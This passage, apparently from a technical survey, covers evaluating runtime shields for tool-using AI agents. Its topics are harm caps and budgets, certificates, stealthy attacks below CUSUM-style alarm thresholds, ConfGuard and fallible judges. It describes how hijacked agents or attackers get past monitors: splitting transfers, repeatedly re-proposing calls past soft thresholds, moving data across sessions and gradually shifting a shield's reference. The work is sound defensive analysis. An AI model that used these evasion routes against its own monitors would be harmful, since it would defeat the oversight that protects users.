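Part of SecureClaw's advantage comes from the fixed message it returns after blocking an action, which suggests a safe next step, such as saving a draft and asking the user for approval. In a sample of 50 attacked tasks, agents completed 86% with these messages and 70% without them, and no attacks succeeded either way.

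The shield itself can cause work to stop. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that material an agent reads can greatly slow a shield that relies on a language model. If the shield's checks have a time limit, the operator must then choose between letting unchecked actions through and blocking legitimate ones.

Detecting a skipped task requires a check that runs even when the agent proposes no action. For the insurance premium, a separate program could check the account the day before payment is due and alert the user if no money has gone out. The attacker must not be able to switch off that program or fake the payment record through the agent, and the alert must arrive while the user still has time to pay.

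## Bounding the harm with caps, budgets and certificates

A policy that can't rule out a harm may still limit how much of it occurs. The rules in Ray's assistant let a hijacked agent pay the wrong person $400, but a cap can stop it from doing so every hour for a month.

### Worst-case harm as a formula

Let h(τ) be the harm that a trace τ causes, in a unit the evaluator chooses, such as dollars lost. Let L(T) be the permitted traces that fit within a horizon T, which can be a number of actions or a period such as 30 days. The worst-case harm is:

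**W(T) = sup { h(τ) : τ ∈ L(T) }**

The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that the harm from any permitted trace never exceeds. It is infinite if that harm has no upper limit. The formula does not include how likely the agent is to carry out a trace, so W(T) is the same for a cautious model and a gullible one. If h is 1 for traces in the harmful set and 0 for all others, W(T) is 1 when the residual set contains a trace within the horizon and 0 otherwise.

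Expected harm is an average, so it depends on how often each trace occurs. Suppose one attack in ten gets past shield A and takes $600, while one in a thousand gets past shield B and takes $60,000. The expected loss is $60 per attack for both, even though shield B has an attack success rate 100 times lower than shield A's and a worst-case harm 100 times greater.

Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, bound expected harm with a gate that scores each proposed action and stops the agent when a score passes a threshold. They replay n logged runs and choose the highest threshold that satisfies

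**(1 + number of runs with harm) / (n + 1) ≤ α**

where α is the acceptable share of harmful runs. With 99 logged runs and α = 5%, the threshold may let through at most four harmful runs. A future run then causes harm with probability at most α, averaged over possible samples of logs. This holds only if the runs are exchangeable, meaning that the future run could swap places with any logged one without changing the probabilities. An attacker who studies the gate and designs a run to pass it breaks that condition.

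Whether harm is averaged over actions or over runs also matters. If a run of 20 actions includes one theft, only 5% of its actions are harmful. In the *G-CARB* experiments, a gate calibrated to harm per action kept that rate within its budget. But at three of the four settings reported, as many runs ended in harm as with no gate (13.3% at two settings and 22.5% at the third).

A low failure rate per task can be misleading in the same way. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if failures are independent, a defence that fails on 5% of tasks has a 51% probability (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of failing at least once in 14 tasks.

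### The payments assistant in numbers

Suppose the cap in Ray's assistant is $500 per payee per day, and harm is the money that leaves the account against the user's wishes. With n payees, the worst case over d days is W = 500 × n × d dollars. The cap doesn't limit n, so W has no upper limit. In practice the attacker can take the whole balance, and the cap only affects how many payees or days that requires.

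A list of 20 approved payees fixes n. Over 30 days, the worst case is 500 × 20 × 30 = $300,000. A further rule that all transfers together may not exceed $2,000 a day lowers it to 2,000 × 30 = $60,000. With a per-payee cap c and an overall cap C, both daily, the general formula is:

**W = d × min(C, n × c)**

If the account holds enough money, a hijacked agent can reach this limit exactly, for example by paying four payees $500 each every day.

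The way the cap is enforced can raise the bound. If the cap resets at midnight, a 30-day period that starts at noon touches 31 calendar dates, so an attacker can take $62,000. If the shield adds a transfer to the total only after the bank confirms it, several simultaneous transfers can each pass a check against the old total. The shield therefore has to reserve the amount before it lets a transfer through.

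The $60,000 is the user's loss, and the attacker may gain much less. If the attacker controls k of the approved payees, the gain over 30 days is at most 30 × min($2,000, $500 × k). This is $0 when k is 0, $15,000 when k is 1, and $60,000 when k is 4 or more. An evaluator who measured only the attacker's gain would report zero if every approved payee were honest, even though $60,000 could go to the wrong people. The payments to friends that Yu, Kim and Choi found with their shield in place were losses of this kind. An honest payee may return the money, but a worst-case figure should subtract only what the user is certain to recover.

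### Which rule to add

Each added rule lowers the worst case but may block legitimate payments. A policy author can compare rules by how much each one reduces W per legitimate payment blocked.

Suppose the user makes 40 legitimate payments in a typical month, totaling $9,000. Five bills of $450, each to a different payee, fall due on the same day. Seven other payments exceed $250, and eight payments go to the ten payees the user pays least often. The table adds each rule separately to the policy with 20 payees and a cap of $500 for each.

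| Added rule | Worst case over 30 days | Reduction | False blocks in the month | Reduction per false block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | – | 0 | – |
| Halve the per-payee cap to $250 | $150,000 | $150,000 | 12 | $12,500 |
| Halve the list to 10 payees | $150,000 | $150,000 | 8 | $18,750 |
| Cap all transfers at $2,000 a day | $60,000 | $240,000 | 1 | $240,000 |
| Cap all transfers at $12,000 in any 30 days | $12,000 | $288,000 | 0 | No false blocks |

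The 30-day cap does best in this example because it only has to leave room for the user's busiest month, while a daily cap has to leave room for the busiest day, and a hijacked agent can make every day that busy. However, an attacker could use up the 30-day cap in two days, and the user's own bill payments would then fail for weeks. Adding the daily cap would leave the worst-case loss at $12,000, but the theft would take at least six days, giving somebody more time to notice. It would also cause one false block.

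How much a rule helps depends on the rules already in place. With the $2,000 daily cap in force, halving the per-payee cap would block 11 more legitimate payments and leave the user's worst-case loss at $60,000, because 20 payees at $250 each still exceed $2,000. But it would halve the gain of an attacker who controls one payee, from $15,000 to $7,500.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) automates a similar comparison. Its algorithm starts with a shield that permits everything and removes one permission at a time until the risk is within budget. It weighs the reduction in risk against how often an agent pursuing the task would use the permission, so it removes permissions the task never needs first. Baheri and Wei don't claim that the final combination is the best possible.

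### One budget for many agents

Capping each agent separately limits a company's total exposure only if the number of agents is also limited. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000. The company tolerated $250,000 of exposure a day, and a price alert made all the agents more likely to buy at once. Every order met the per-agent limits, yet exposure exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount. The limits were enough for ten agents, but with 1,000 agents exposure reached 48 times the tolerance. A budget shared by all the agents kept exposure within the tolerance in every run.

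The shared budget counts each order at 52% of its price, a cautious estimate of the loss remaining after refunds and other recovery. A budget of $250,000 therefore allows about $481,000 of orders. When simulated attackers split a $1.5 million transfer into small payments, the per-agent limits allowed the full amount, while the shared budget allowed $459,000.

The guarantee depends on those charges being right. When attackers could pass off final transfers as refundable, $1.0 million got through and exposure exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. In another test, the event that set off the buying also cut average recovery from 75% to 25% of the price. Exposure then exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, even though the recorded charges were within budget.

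Other harm budgets have the same weakness. *CASEL* (2026) bounds expected harm only if the estimate for each step is at least as high as that step's true expected harm. The guarantee in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise requires valid upper bounds on the price of each action. A plain cap on dollars sent avoids the problem because the shield can read the amount from the transfer.

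A shared budget also interferes with legitimate work. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, it admitted all the routine orders before the price alert but only 14% of the orders the alert caused. Once the agents had used up the budget, later routine orders had to wait for the next period. Doubling the budget left room for more orders, but exposure then exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs.

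### Blast radius in Bounded Agents

Many harms have no natural unit like dollars. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives every resource, such as a document or a database, a score from 0 to 1 for the damage its misuse could do. The scores apply along a chain of delegation, in which a user instructs an agent and the agent hands parts of the task to sub-agents. Each member of the chain has a set of resources it may use, R, a ceiling on its total score, and a record of the score already used. Muruaga defines the maximal blast radius of member i as:

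**BR(i) = R(i) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(i) − used(i) }**

These are the resources that member i may use and can still afford. Muruaga's monotonicity theorem is that BR(i) ⊆ BR(i − 1), so a sub-agent can never reach a resource that was out of reach for whoever delegated to it. The proof has three parts:

1. Delegation can only shrink the set of permitted resources.
2. The ceiling can stay the same or fall, but not rise.
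3. The sub-agent inherits the score already used and can only add to it.

The sub-agent's remaining budget is therefore no larger than its parent's, and anything it can afford was affordable one step earlier.

The theorem allows the two sets to be equal, so a longer chain isn't necessarily safer. By default, Muruaga multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each step, which lowers it from 1.0 to 0.49 in two steps. If every resource a task uses scores below 0.49 and the agents have used none of the budget, the lower ceiling excludes nothing. The theorem also compares members of the chain only with each other, so it doesn't limit how much harm the agent at the top can do.

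The scores depend on weights that somebody has to assign. Muruaga's default weights are 0.4 for the number of people or systems affected, 0.4 for irreversibility and 0.2 for sensitivity. In an illustrative table, opening a customer record rates 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 on these factors, for a score of 0.72, while sending an external email rates 0.7, 1.0 and 0.5, for a score of 0.78. An agent with 0.75 of its budget left may open the record but not send the email. If a security team set sensitivity to 0.6 and the other weights to 0.2, the record would score 0.86 and the email 0.64, so the same agent could send the email but not open the record. The theorem holds with either set of weights, so an evaluator can't use it to choose between them.

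A ceiling may also offer little protection against attacks that use low-scoring resources. Muruaga tested 609 combinations of user task and attack with a fully hijacked agent, and 18 attacks succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, usually creating a calendar event. A calendar entry scores 0.14, so a ceiling of 1.0 would allow seven new entries if each one added its score to the total.

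Muruaga's system also starts afresh with each session. In one test, an attacker got through by having the agent read data in one session and send it in another, which Muruaga lists as a known limitation. A per-session budget doesn't bound the monthly total unless something also limits the number of sessions.

Wu and colleagues' shield carries its counts over from one task to the next. For violations that fixed rules can recognise, it limits the number of unauthorised irreversible actions to a constant, however many tasks the agent performs and even if every model-based check gives the result the attacker wants. For violations the rules can't recognise, including a theft that satisfies every rule, the limit holds only on average and depends on a fallible judge. If the judge's minimum detection rate halves, that part of the limit doubles.

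### Hard limits and soft thresholds in RATION

A hard limit blocks any action that would exceed it, while a soft threshold triggers a response and may then allow the action. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses both in a shield that tracks an agent's actions over a whole task.

A language model extracts the hard limits from the user's request before the task starts, for example "at most $200 per transfer" or "at most three emails". The soft thresholds cover the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text the model processes. Each threshold starts at the 95th percentile of past runs of similar tasks without attacks.

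When a call would exceed a soft threshold, the shield holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider whether the user's request requires the call, and raises the threshold by 50%. The agent can then propose the same call again, and the shield lets it through if it is within the new threshold and breaks no hard rule. A threshold that starts at θ is θ × 1.5ᵏ after k interventions.

Suppose the threshold is 10 data-changing calls, and a hijacked agent ignores every request to reconsider. Leaving aside the other two thresholds, the shield holds the 11th call, then the 16th, 23rd, 34th, 51st and 76th, and lets each one through on the second attempt. The agent can make 100 such calls with six interruptions and 1,000 with 12. The threshold therefore puts no upper limit on the harm, and the number of interruptions grows only with the logarithm of the number of calls.

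Soft thresholds can still help when the model can reconsider. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, the hard limits and a list of allowed tools cut attack success from 53.7% to 5.9%. Adding the soft thresholds cut it to 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. On the telecom tasks of DTap, another benchmark, attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time with or without the soft thresholds. An evaluator who assumes the agent is hijacked can't count the soft thresholds' improvement on AgentDyn towards a worst-case bound.

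An operator could turn a soft threshold into a bound by allowing only a fixed number of increases. With three increases, the agent in the example could make at most 33 data-changing calls, because 10 × 1.5³ = 33.75. Du and colleagues suggest asking the user, when one is available, what to do about a violation.

If the language model fails twice to extract the hard limits in a valid form, the shield runs the task without them. A worst-case figure has to account for this unless the operator changes the shield to refuse such tasks.

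### Certificates that hold for any controller

Caps suit harms that add up. For a harm that is serious even if it happens only once, such as the deletion of a production database, an evaluator may want to bound its probability instead. Baheri and Wei calculate such a bound for every controller the shield allows. A controller is whatever chooses the actions, including a language model that an attacker controls.

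Their shield describes the current situation s by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. For each situation it lists the permitted actions, which always include stopping and handing over to a person. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. With k actions left, the worst-case probability of harm is:

**Vₖ(s) = max over permitted a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₖ₋₁(s′)**

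The sum runs over all possible next situations s′. V is always 1 in an unsafe situation, and V₀ is 0 in every other situation. The calculation works backwards from the last action and assumes the controller always picks the permitted action most likely to end in harm. Like W, the result is a supremum over controllers, but tool results follow probabilities instead of taking their worst values.

Nobody knows P exactly, so Baheri and Wei estimate it from logs and give each estimate a margin of error. They then repeat the calculation with the most dangerous probabilities inside those margins. If the logs contain too few examples of an action, they let any outcome on a list of possible outcomes have probability 1. With a chosen confidence, such as 95%, no controller behind the shield can then cause harm with a probability higher than the certified one.

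Baheri and Wei tried this in a simulated file system, where an agent had to obtain confirmation and then change a file in production. Harm could come from modifying or deleting production files under permissions gained before confirmation, or from deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs recorded 4,000 episodes in which a competent agent did neither. They built five shields from these logs, let an adversarial controller take up to ten actions under each shield, and repeated the experiment with 200 random seeds.

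| Shield | Treatment of gaps in the logs | Certified risk | Adversary caused harm | Actions forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | Treats estimates as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Policy-specific | Covers only the logged agent | 0%, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Count threshold | Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | None given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian | Adds a prior assumption to the data | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
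| Robust | Assumes the worst within the margins | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The last column is the share of the 96 combinations of situation and action that each shield forbade. The robust shield forbade four of them. The plug-in shield gave the harmful outcomes a probability of zero because they never appeared in the logs. It therefore certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and the adversary caused harm on every seed.

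A competent agent completed 99% of its tasks behind each of the five shields, even the one that forbade 80.2% of the combinations. The tasks were all of one narrow kind that needs few actions, so this result doesn't show how much the same restrictions would hinder an assistant with more varied work.

The policy-specific certificate was correct for the logged agent, which never chose the dangerous actions. But a hijacked agent is a different controller that can choose any action the shield permits. One controller's risk cannot exceed the supremum over all controllers, so it gives only a lower bound on the worst case.

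Baheri and Wei also tested the robust shield on six configurations of small language models and the scripted agent. In some episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction meant as an attack. Without the shield, between zero and 84.7% of episodes were unsafe, depending on the controller, while none of the 1,050 episodes run with the shield were unsafe. One 7-billion-parameter model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacked episodes when unshielded. The shield stopped the resulting deletions, and the model's task success stayed at 55.3%.

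The certificate depends on several assumptions:

- **The recorded facts are sufficient.** Nothing else about the past may affect what an action leads to.
- **Harm is permanent, and stopping is safe.** This leaves out harm by omission, such as an unpaid insurance premium.
- **The environment responds to the action alone.** The same action must have the same probabilities whoever chose it.
- **The list of possible outcomes is complete.** If an action can have a result that nobody listed, the guarantee fails.

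Baheri and Wei tested the first assumption by checking whether earlier situations helped predict the next one. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, the test detected a problem in 4 of the 7 cases it could check. They warn that passing the test doesn't prove the facts are sufficient.

The certificate would not apply if an attacker could change what the tools return, for example by forging a confirmation, because the probabilities of what follows each choice would no longer match the logs. The hidden instructions in the experiment changed the model's choices but not these probabilities.

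The certificate also covers only one task of limited length. If each task has a certified risk of at most 5%, the bound on the risk over 20 tasks is 100%, which is uninformative. An operator who runs 100 tasks a day and wants the risk over a year to stay below 1% needs a certified risk of about 0.00003% per task. Collecting more logs may not be enough to reach that level. In a separate test on a small grid, where the true worst-case risk of the shield was 0.9%, the certified risk was still 2.3% with 120,000 logged episodes. A shield that closes every route to the harm can have a certified risk of exactly zero, which stays zero over any number of tasks.

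## Slow harm below an alarm threshold

Some shields cap harm by counting it. Others permit any behaviour close enough to normal and raise an alarm when it deviates beyond a threshold. That threshold determines how much an attacker can do without raising the alarm, and small permitted deviations can add up to serious damage.

Much of the work on this problem concerns industrial control systems. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) studied attackers who falsify sensor readings or commands in water plants and power grids. Such equipment obeys physical laws, so software can predict the next sensor reading. If an inlet valve opens, the water level should rise by a known amount. The difference between the predicted and reported readings is called the residual, and a large residual sets off an alarm. The alarm blocks an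 attack only if the operator makes the system stop when it sounds, and Urbina and colleagues treat the right response as an open problem.

### An attacker who never sets off the alarm

Urbina and colleagues ran some of their tests in a room-sized water-treatment plant. In one stage, a pump adds hydrochloric acid when the water's pH rises above 7.05 and stops when the pH falls below 6.95. Water with a pH below 5 would damage the plant's filters and pipes.

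The first attacks were crude. One faked a high pH reading so that the pump kept running, and another kept the pump on while reporting that it was off. A detector that tracked deviations over time caught 100% of the attacks, including these two and several random ones.

They then assumed a stronger attacker, who knows the physical model, the detector and its threshold, and always stays just below that threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold, the attacker adjusts the attack to stay below the new one. The detection rate against this attacker is zero by definition, so detectors have to be compared by how much damage the attacker can do without setting them off. Against a detector using a linear model like the one that had caught every crude attack, this attacker pushed the pH below 5 within four minutes.

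### Tests with and without memory

A stateless test checks one residual at a time and raises an alarm when rₖ ≥ τ, where rₖ is the size of the residual at step k and τ is the threshold.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running score S of past deviations:

**S₀ = 0, Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + rₖ − δ)**

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds τ, then resets S to zero. The allowance δ must exceed the average residual in normal operation, so that ordinary noise doesn't push S steadily upwards.

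Suppose there is no noise and a sensor reports a tank's water level every second, with τ = 10 mm for both tests and δ = 1 mm. Each prediction starts from the last reported level, so a false reading also shifts the predictions that follow. An attacker makes each reading 9 mm lower than the model predicts. The stateless test never raises an alarm, and after 100 readings the reported level is 900 mm too low. The CUSUM score is 8 mm after the first reading and 16 mm after the second, which sets off the alarm.

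An attacker who knows about CUSUM can do better by using a deviation of 11 mm once, which brings the score to exactly 10, and then 1 mm per reading. Over n readings, the largest undetected errors are:

**stateless: just under n × τ; CUSUM: τ + n × δ**

| Readings | Largest undetected error, stateless | Largest undetected error, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 mm | 11 mm |
| 10 | 100 mm | 20 mm |
| 100 | 1,000 mm | 110 mm |
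| 1,000 | 10,000 mm | 1,010 mm |

In the test plant, the inlet closes when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. An attacker therefore has to hide 300 mm of water. At the example's settings, that takes about 30 seconds with the stateless test and nearly five minutes with CUSUM. CUSUM's memory slows the attacker almost tenfold, but the error can still grow without limit if the attack can go on indefinitely. The operator can't solve this by setting δ to zero, because normal noise would then accumulate until it set off the alarm.

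### Damage against false alarms

The example gives both tests the same threshold, but they might produce false alarms at very different rates. To compare detectors fairly, Urbina and colleagues plot the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time against the expected time between false alarms, for each threshold. They estimate the time between false alarms by running the system without attacks and dividing the running time by the number of alarms. The better detector has the lower curve, because it allows less deviation for the same frequency of false alarms.

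They prefer the time between false alarms to a false-alarm rate because operators can judge it directly. A rate of 0.1% could mean one false alarm a day or one a minute, depending on how often the detector makes a decision.

The two axes need different kinds of evidence. Data from a working plant gives the most realistic count of false alarms, but nobody can attack one to measure the damage. A simulation allows any attack but counts false alarms less reliably. Urbina and colleagues therefore used the test plant, recorded traffic from a large US water facility and a simulated power grid.

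Urbina and colleagues tried 20 undetected attacks on the test plant's water tank, which lasted 40 minutes on average. The stateless test prevented an overflow only at very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented an overflow at a setting that produced one false alarm every 170 minutes. The researchers consider that rate tolerable, though it amounts to more than eight false alarms a day from a single tank.

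For the pH stage, no model could keep the water above pH 5 forever. The attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5 against the most detailed nonlinear model and less than three against the linear one, so better prediction gave the operator more time to notice.

At the US water facility, the researchers calculated how far an attacker could falsify the recorded signals over ten minutes. CUSUM again allowed less damage than the stateless test when both had the same time between false alarms. Predicting each signal from a closely related one as well as from its own past reduced the damage further, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two signals. In the plots for this comparison, the scale runs from 90 to 160 units per second for CUSUM and goes up to 800 for the stateless test.

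The power-grid simulation had a target frequency of 60 Hz. The plotted scale for the attacker's deviation runs up to 20 Hz for a model that used only past readings, but only to 0.7 Hz for one that also used the control commands. Even a 0.7 Hz deviation could be serious, since a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can permanently damage equipment. CUSUM did better with both models, except at thresholds so low that false alarms came every 2.4 seconds.

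The harm depended on the controller as well as the detector. When the attacker manipulated the equipment that adjusts the grid's frequency, a simple controller allowed a lasting frequency error. A controller that also responded to accumulated error eventually brought the frequency back to 60 Hz, though the temporary deviation could still be large. This second controller did not protect against false sensor readings in this way.

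*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) supports the case for memory with a theoretical comparison. For attacks that never raise an alarm, the long-run limit on the estimation error was at least twice as high with a memoryless chi-squared test as with CUSUM, at false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%. This result applies to systems in which errors fade by themselves, unlike a water tank, where extra water stays until something removes it.

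An evaluator should also measure the false-alarm rate instead of deriving it from a convenient noise model. In *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019) warn that assuming Gaussian (bell-curve) noise can make the real rate much higher than the designer intended. They propose a threshold that keeps the rate within its limit for a whole family of noise distributions, and show that this protection must be weighed against the damage a stealthy attacker can do.

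None of these tests helps if the attacker controls every sensor and actuator. The attacker can then report what the model predicts while doing something else to the equipment, and the residual stays at zero apart from noise.

### A physical rule for maintenance agents

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) applies a similar idea to an AI agent that schedules maintenance. A prediction model uses recent sensor data to estimate how many operating cycles a machine has left, up to 125. A language model then reads the relevant manual and creates a work order. An attacker can tamper with the sensor data, plant text in the manuals, or both.

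The shield has two parts. The first checks the estimate against the physical rule that a machine's remaining life cannot rise, and can fall by at most one cycle for each cycle the machine runs. It takes the last 30 estimates it accepted for the machine, adjusts them for the time that has passed, and uses their median as a reference. If the new estimate differs too much from the reference, the shield passes the decision to a person. Arunkumar and colleagues set the tolerance using complete histories of healthy operation, so that on average at most 5% of a machine's decisions go to a person when there is no attack.

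The second part checks the agent's decision. A fixed rule uses the estimate and its margin of error to choose between immediate maintenance, an inspection and no action, and the shield rejects a work order whose urgency doesn't match. (As printed, the rule calls for immediate maintenance only when the top of the interval is below 25 cycles. With a margin of about 28 cycles, the estimate would have to be negative, and the shield would not accept it. The reported attack results make sense only if the bottom of the interval triggers maintenance, which happens at estimates below about 53.)

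The adaptive attacker knows the physical limits, the tolerance, the margin of error and the decision rule, but can't change the prediction model, the shield or the data used to calibrate them.

The main results cover an attacker who gets one attempt on a machine whose history is still clean. The test data covered 100 simulated aircraft engines at 10,196 points in time. At each point, Arunkumar and colleagues calculated whether shifting the estimate by up to 65 cycles could cause a harmful decision without alerting a person. They compared their physical rule with a simpler shield that only checks whether the estimate falls within a fixed range.

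With the fixed range, the attacker could trigger needless maintenance at 52.9% of the points where an engine was healthy (more than 60 cycles left). The physical rule cut that to 4.6%. For engines with fewer than 25 cycles left, the attacker could suppress necessary maintenance at 15.1% of points with the fixed range and at none with the physical rule. Without an attack, the physical rule sent 2.7% of decisions to a person.

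A statistical outlier detector caught every instance of a fixed attack on the same engines, but an attacker who knew its threshold could trigger needless maintenance on 50.4% of the healthy cases tested.

The results were weaker on other data. For simulated engines with six operating conditions, the physical rule reduced the share of points where the attacker could suppress maintenance from 80.8% to 9.9%. On data from a real metro system's air-production unit, the share fell from 50.0% to 18.3%. The tolerance there was 2.5 days, wider than the two-day maintenance threshold it was supposed to protect.

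### One attempt and many

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested an attacker who plans a new change at every reading from the time the machine starts to degrade. The table gives the share of healthy cases in which each attacker could cause needless maintenance and the share of failing cases in which each could suppress necessary maintenance.

| Attacker | Harm | Fixed range | Physical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
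| One attempt, clean history | Needless maintenance | 52.9% | 4.6% |
| One attempt, clean history | Suppressed maintenance | 15.1% | 0% |
| New plan at every reading | Needless maintenance | 100% | 63.8% |
| New plan at every reading | Suppressed maintenance | 22.1% | 22.1% |

The persistent attacker succeeds because every accepted estimate becomes part of the history that the shield uses to judge the next one. An engine at the 125-cycle maximum is about 72 cycles above the level that triggers maintenance. The attacker can lower the estimate by about 21 cycles at each reading, so four readings are enough to trigger maintenance. The shield didn't alert anyone before the harm on any attacked engine.

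Repetition doesn't explain the whole difference between 4.6% and 63.8%. The one-attempt test limits the attacker to 65 cycles, while the persistent test allows any shift that sensor tampering could produce. The persistent attacker is also idealised and can choose any estimate within that range, so 63.8% is an upper estimate of what this kind of attack achieves.

The physical rule gave no extra protection against suppressed maintenance in the persistent test. The rate was 22.1% even without a shield, because the prediction model was much harder to push upwards than downwards. The typical shift was 8.8 cycles upwards and 67.0 downwards. A different prediction model might not have this accidental protection.

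Making the shield stricter helps only a little. In a version that used five past estimates, raising the target for unnecessary referrals from 5% to 20% cut the persistent attacker's success from 86.8% to 77.5%, but raised the added cost of referrals from $1.33 to $7.44 per decision. The two settings give two points on a curve like Urbina and colleagues', which plots damage against the burden of false alarms.

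A more promising change is to stop the attacker from moving the reference. When the shield updated its reference only at inspections, held every 25 cycles, needless maintenance fell from 63.8% to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles, it was 65.5%, because the reference was too old to track the engine's condition closely.

A limit on each step therefore does little to limit the total change over a campaign if each step starts where the last one ended. Suppose the shield on Ray's payments assistant had no cap but allowed any payment up to 10% larger than the previous one. Starting from $200, an attacker could reach a payment of about $1,345 after 20 increases, and every payment would look close to normal. A rule that compared each payment with a fixed $200 would allow at most $220 at a time, though the shield would still need to limit the number of payments.

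### Harm outside the rule, and the cost of alarms

ConfGuard's second check protects only the urgency of a work order. Arunkumar and colleagues planted text that left the urgency correct but changed the part number, the technician's required certification or the scheduled time. These attacks succeeded in 16% of cases with the complete shield and 18% with a defensive prompt alone. Adding a monitor that tracked where each value came from cut their success rate to zero, but the share of these decisions sent to a person rose to 24%.

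The shield protects the urgency field because a missed engine failure is estimated to cost $50,000, while a mistake in one of the other fields costs roughly $100 to $2,000. That priority is sensible for a single mistake, but an attacker who can corrupt the other fields in many work orders could still do expensive damage, and the shield would record each order as correct.

The urgency check can also make a sensor attack worse. When the attacker had corrupted the estimate, the language model sometimes chose a harmless inspection. The shield rejected that choice because the false estimate indicated that maintenance was needed immediately, and the model chose maintenance on its second attempt. The sensor attack succeeded in 88% of cases with only the urgency check, 54% with the defensive prompt, and 12% with both checks.

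An attacker may also want to set off the alarm, and could tamper with the sensors to trigger the physical rule as often as possible, forcing the shield to refer 96.1% of decisions to people. Arunkumar and colleagues assume that each referral takes half an hour and costs $45, so reviews would cost about $43 per decision. At 100 decisions a day, staff would spend about 48 hours a day on reviews. The agent makes no harmful decisions under this attack, but it also does almost no useful work.

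This attack is easy to notice, and Arunkumar and colleagues suggest treating an unusual number of referrals as a sign of it. They have not tested that idea or a limit on referrals. Urbina and colleagues' metric covers only attackers who avoid alarms, so it leaves out this harm. An evaluator therefore needs a separate test for attackers who don't mind being noticed.

### Agents without physics

An assistant that sends email has no equivalent of the water tank's equations, because no law of nature determines whom the user should write to next. The harm may also come all at once, since a single normal-looking email can reveal a password. A test that sums small deviations can help only when the harm, or at least evidence of it, builds up over several steps.

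Some attacks on agents work gradually. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of long attacks, includes cases in which pieces of planted text look harmless individually but together change what the agent is trying to do. The agent-oversight systems reviewed in *Bistable by Construction* (2026) apply thresholds to individual actions and don't accumulate evidence over time. If those systems are typical, most shields are poorly suited to gradual attacks.

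A model of the agent's normal behaviour can substitute for physics. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that learns from successful runs to predict the agent's next step, then uses CUSUM to add up the prediction errors. It uses the meaning of the agent's output, measures of the language model's uncertainty, and details of each action. The monitor is designed to catch failures, though, and an attacker who knew how it worked could try to stay close to its predictions. A learned model of normal behaviour puts no physical limit on the damage an attacker can do while staying within it. The outlier detector in the engine tests had the same weakness.

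Another option is to add up suspicion scores over time. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, tested this on agents facing attackers who spread their instructions over a long run. A detector scored each piece of text and raised an alarm at 0.50, while CUSUM added up the amounts by which scores exceeded the typical harmless score of about 0.43.

In attacks that tried to copy code to an outside repository, the planted instructions raised the accumulated score more than harmless insertions did in 17 of 24 comparisons. This is weak evidence because the comparisons came from only four attacks and six harmless runs. The method failed on a broader set of actions, including downloads and file operations. There, the planted instructions typically scored 0.41, below the allowance, and all three attacks added nothing to the accumulated score. Corll concludes that accumulation can amplify a difference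 the detector already picks up but can't create one.

CUSUM subtracts its allowance once per observation, however much time has passed, so an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day gets 100 times the daily allowance of one that takes 10. A hijacked agent can therefore raise its daily allowance by acting more often. An evaluator who wants a daily limit has to cap the number of actions per day or define the allowance per unit of time.

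A spending cap avoids this problem because it works like CUSUM with δ set to zero, so the total never shrinks between payments, regardless of how fast the agent acts. Setting δ to zero works here because a record of payments, unlike a sensor, has no noise to accumulate.

When the shield can't count the harm directly, it needs an independent way to check what the agent reports. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) derives an upper limit on the map errors that a stealthy insider can cause in a team of robots that can verify one another's measurements at a cost. Similarly, the shield for an office assistant might compare an invoice with a purchase order, or a refund request with a delivery record. These records can restrict an attacker much as physics does, provided the agent can't edit them and the attacker can't create them.

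## When the shield depends on a fallible judge

A shield can check an invoice against a purchase order by comparing two numbers. It has no similar record to show whether an email contains private data, so the privacy rule in Ray's assistant relies on a judge. The enforceability theorem assumes that the judge is always correct. If the judge can be wrong, the shield enforces a different policy from the one the operator wrote, and an attacker only has to satisfy the policy the shield enforces.

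### The written policy and the enforced policy

The privacy rule, as enforced, stops the assistant from sending an unapproved recipient any email that the judge flags. The permitted language therefore includes emails whose private data the judge misses and excludes harmless emails that it flags by mistake. An evaluator has to work out the residual set, L ∩ H, from this enforced rule.

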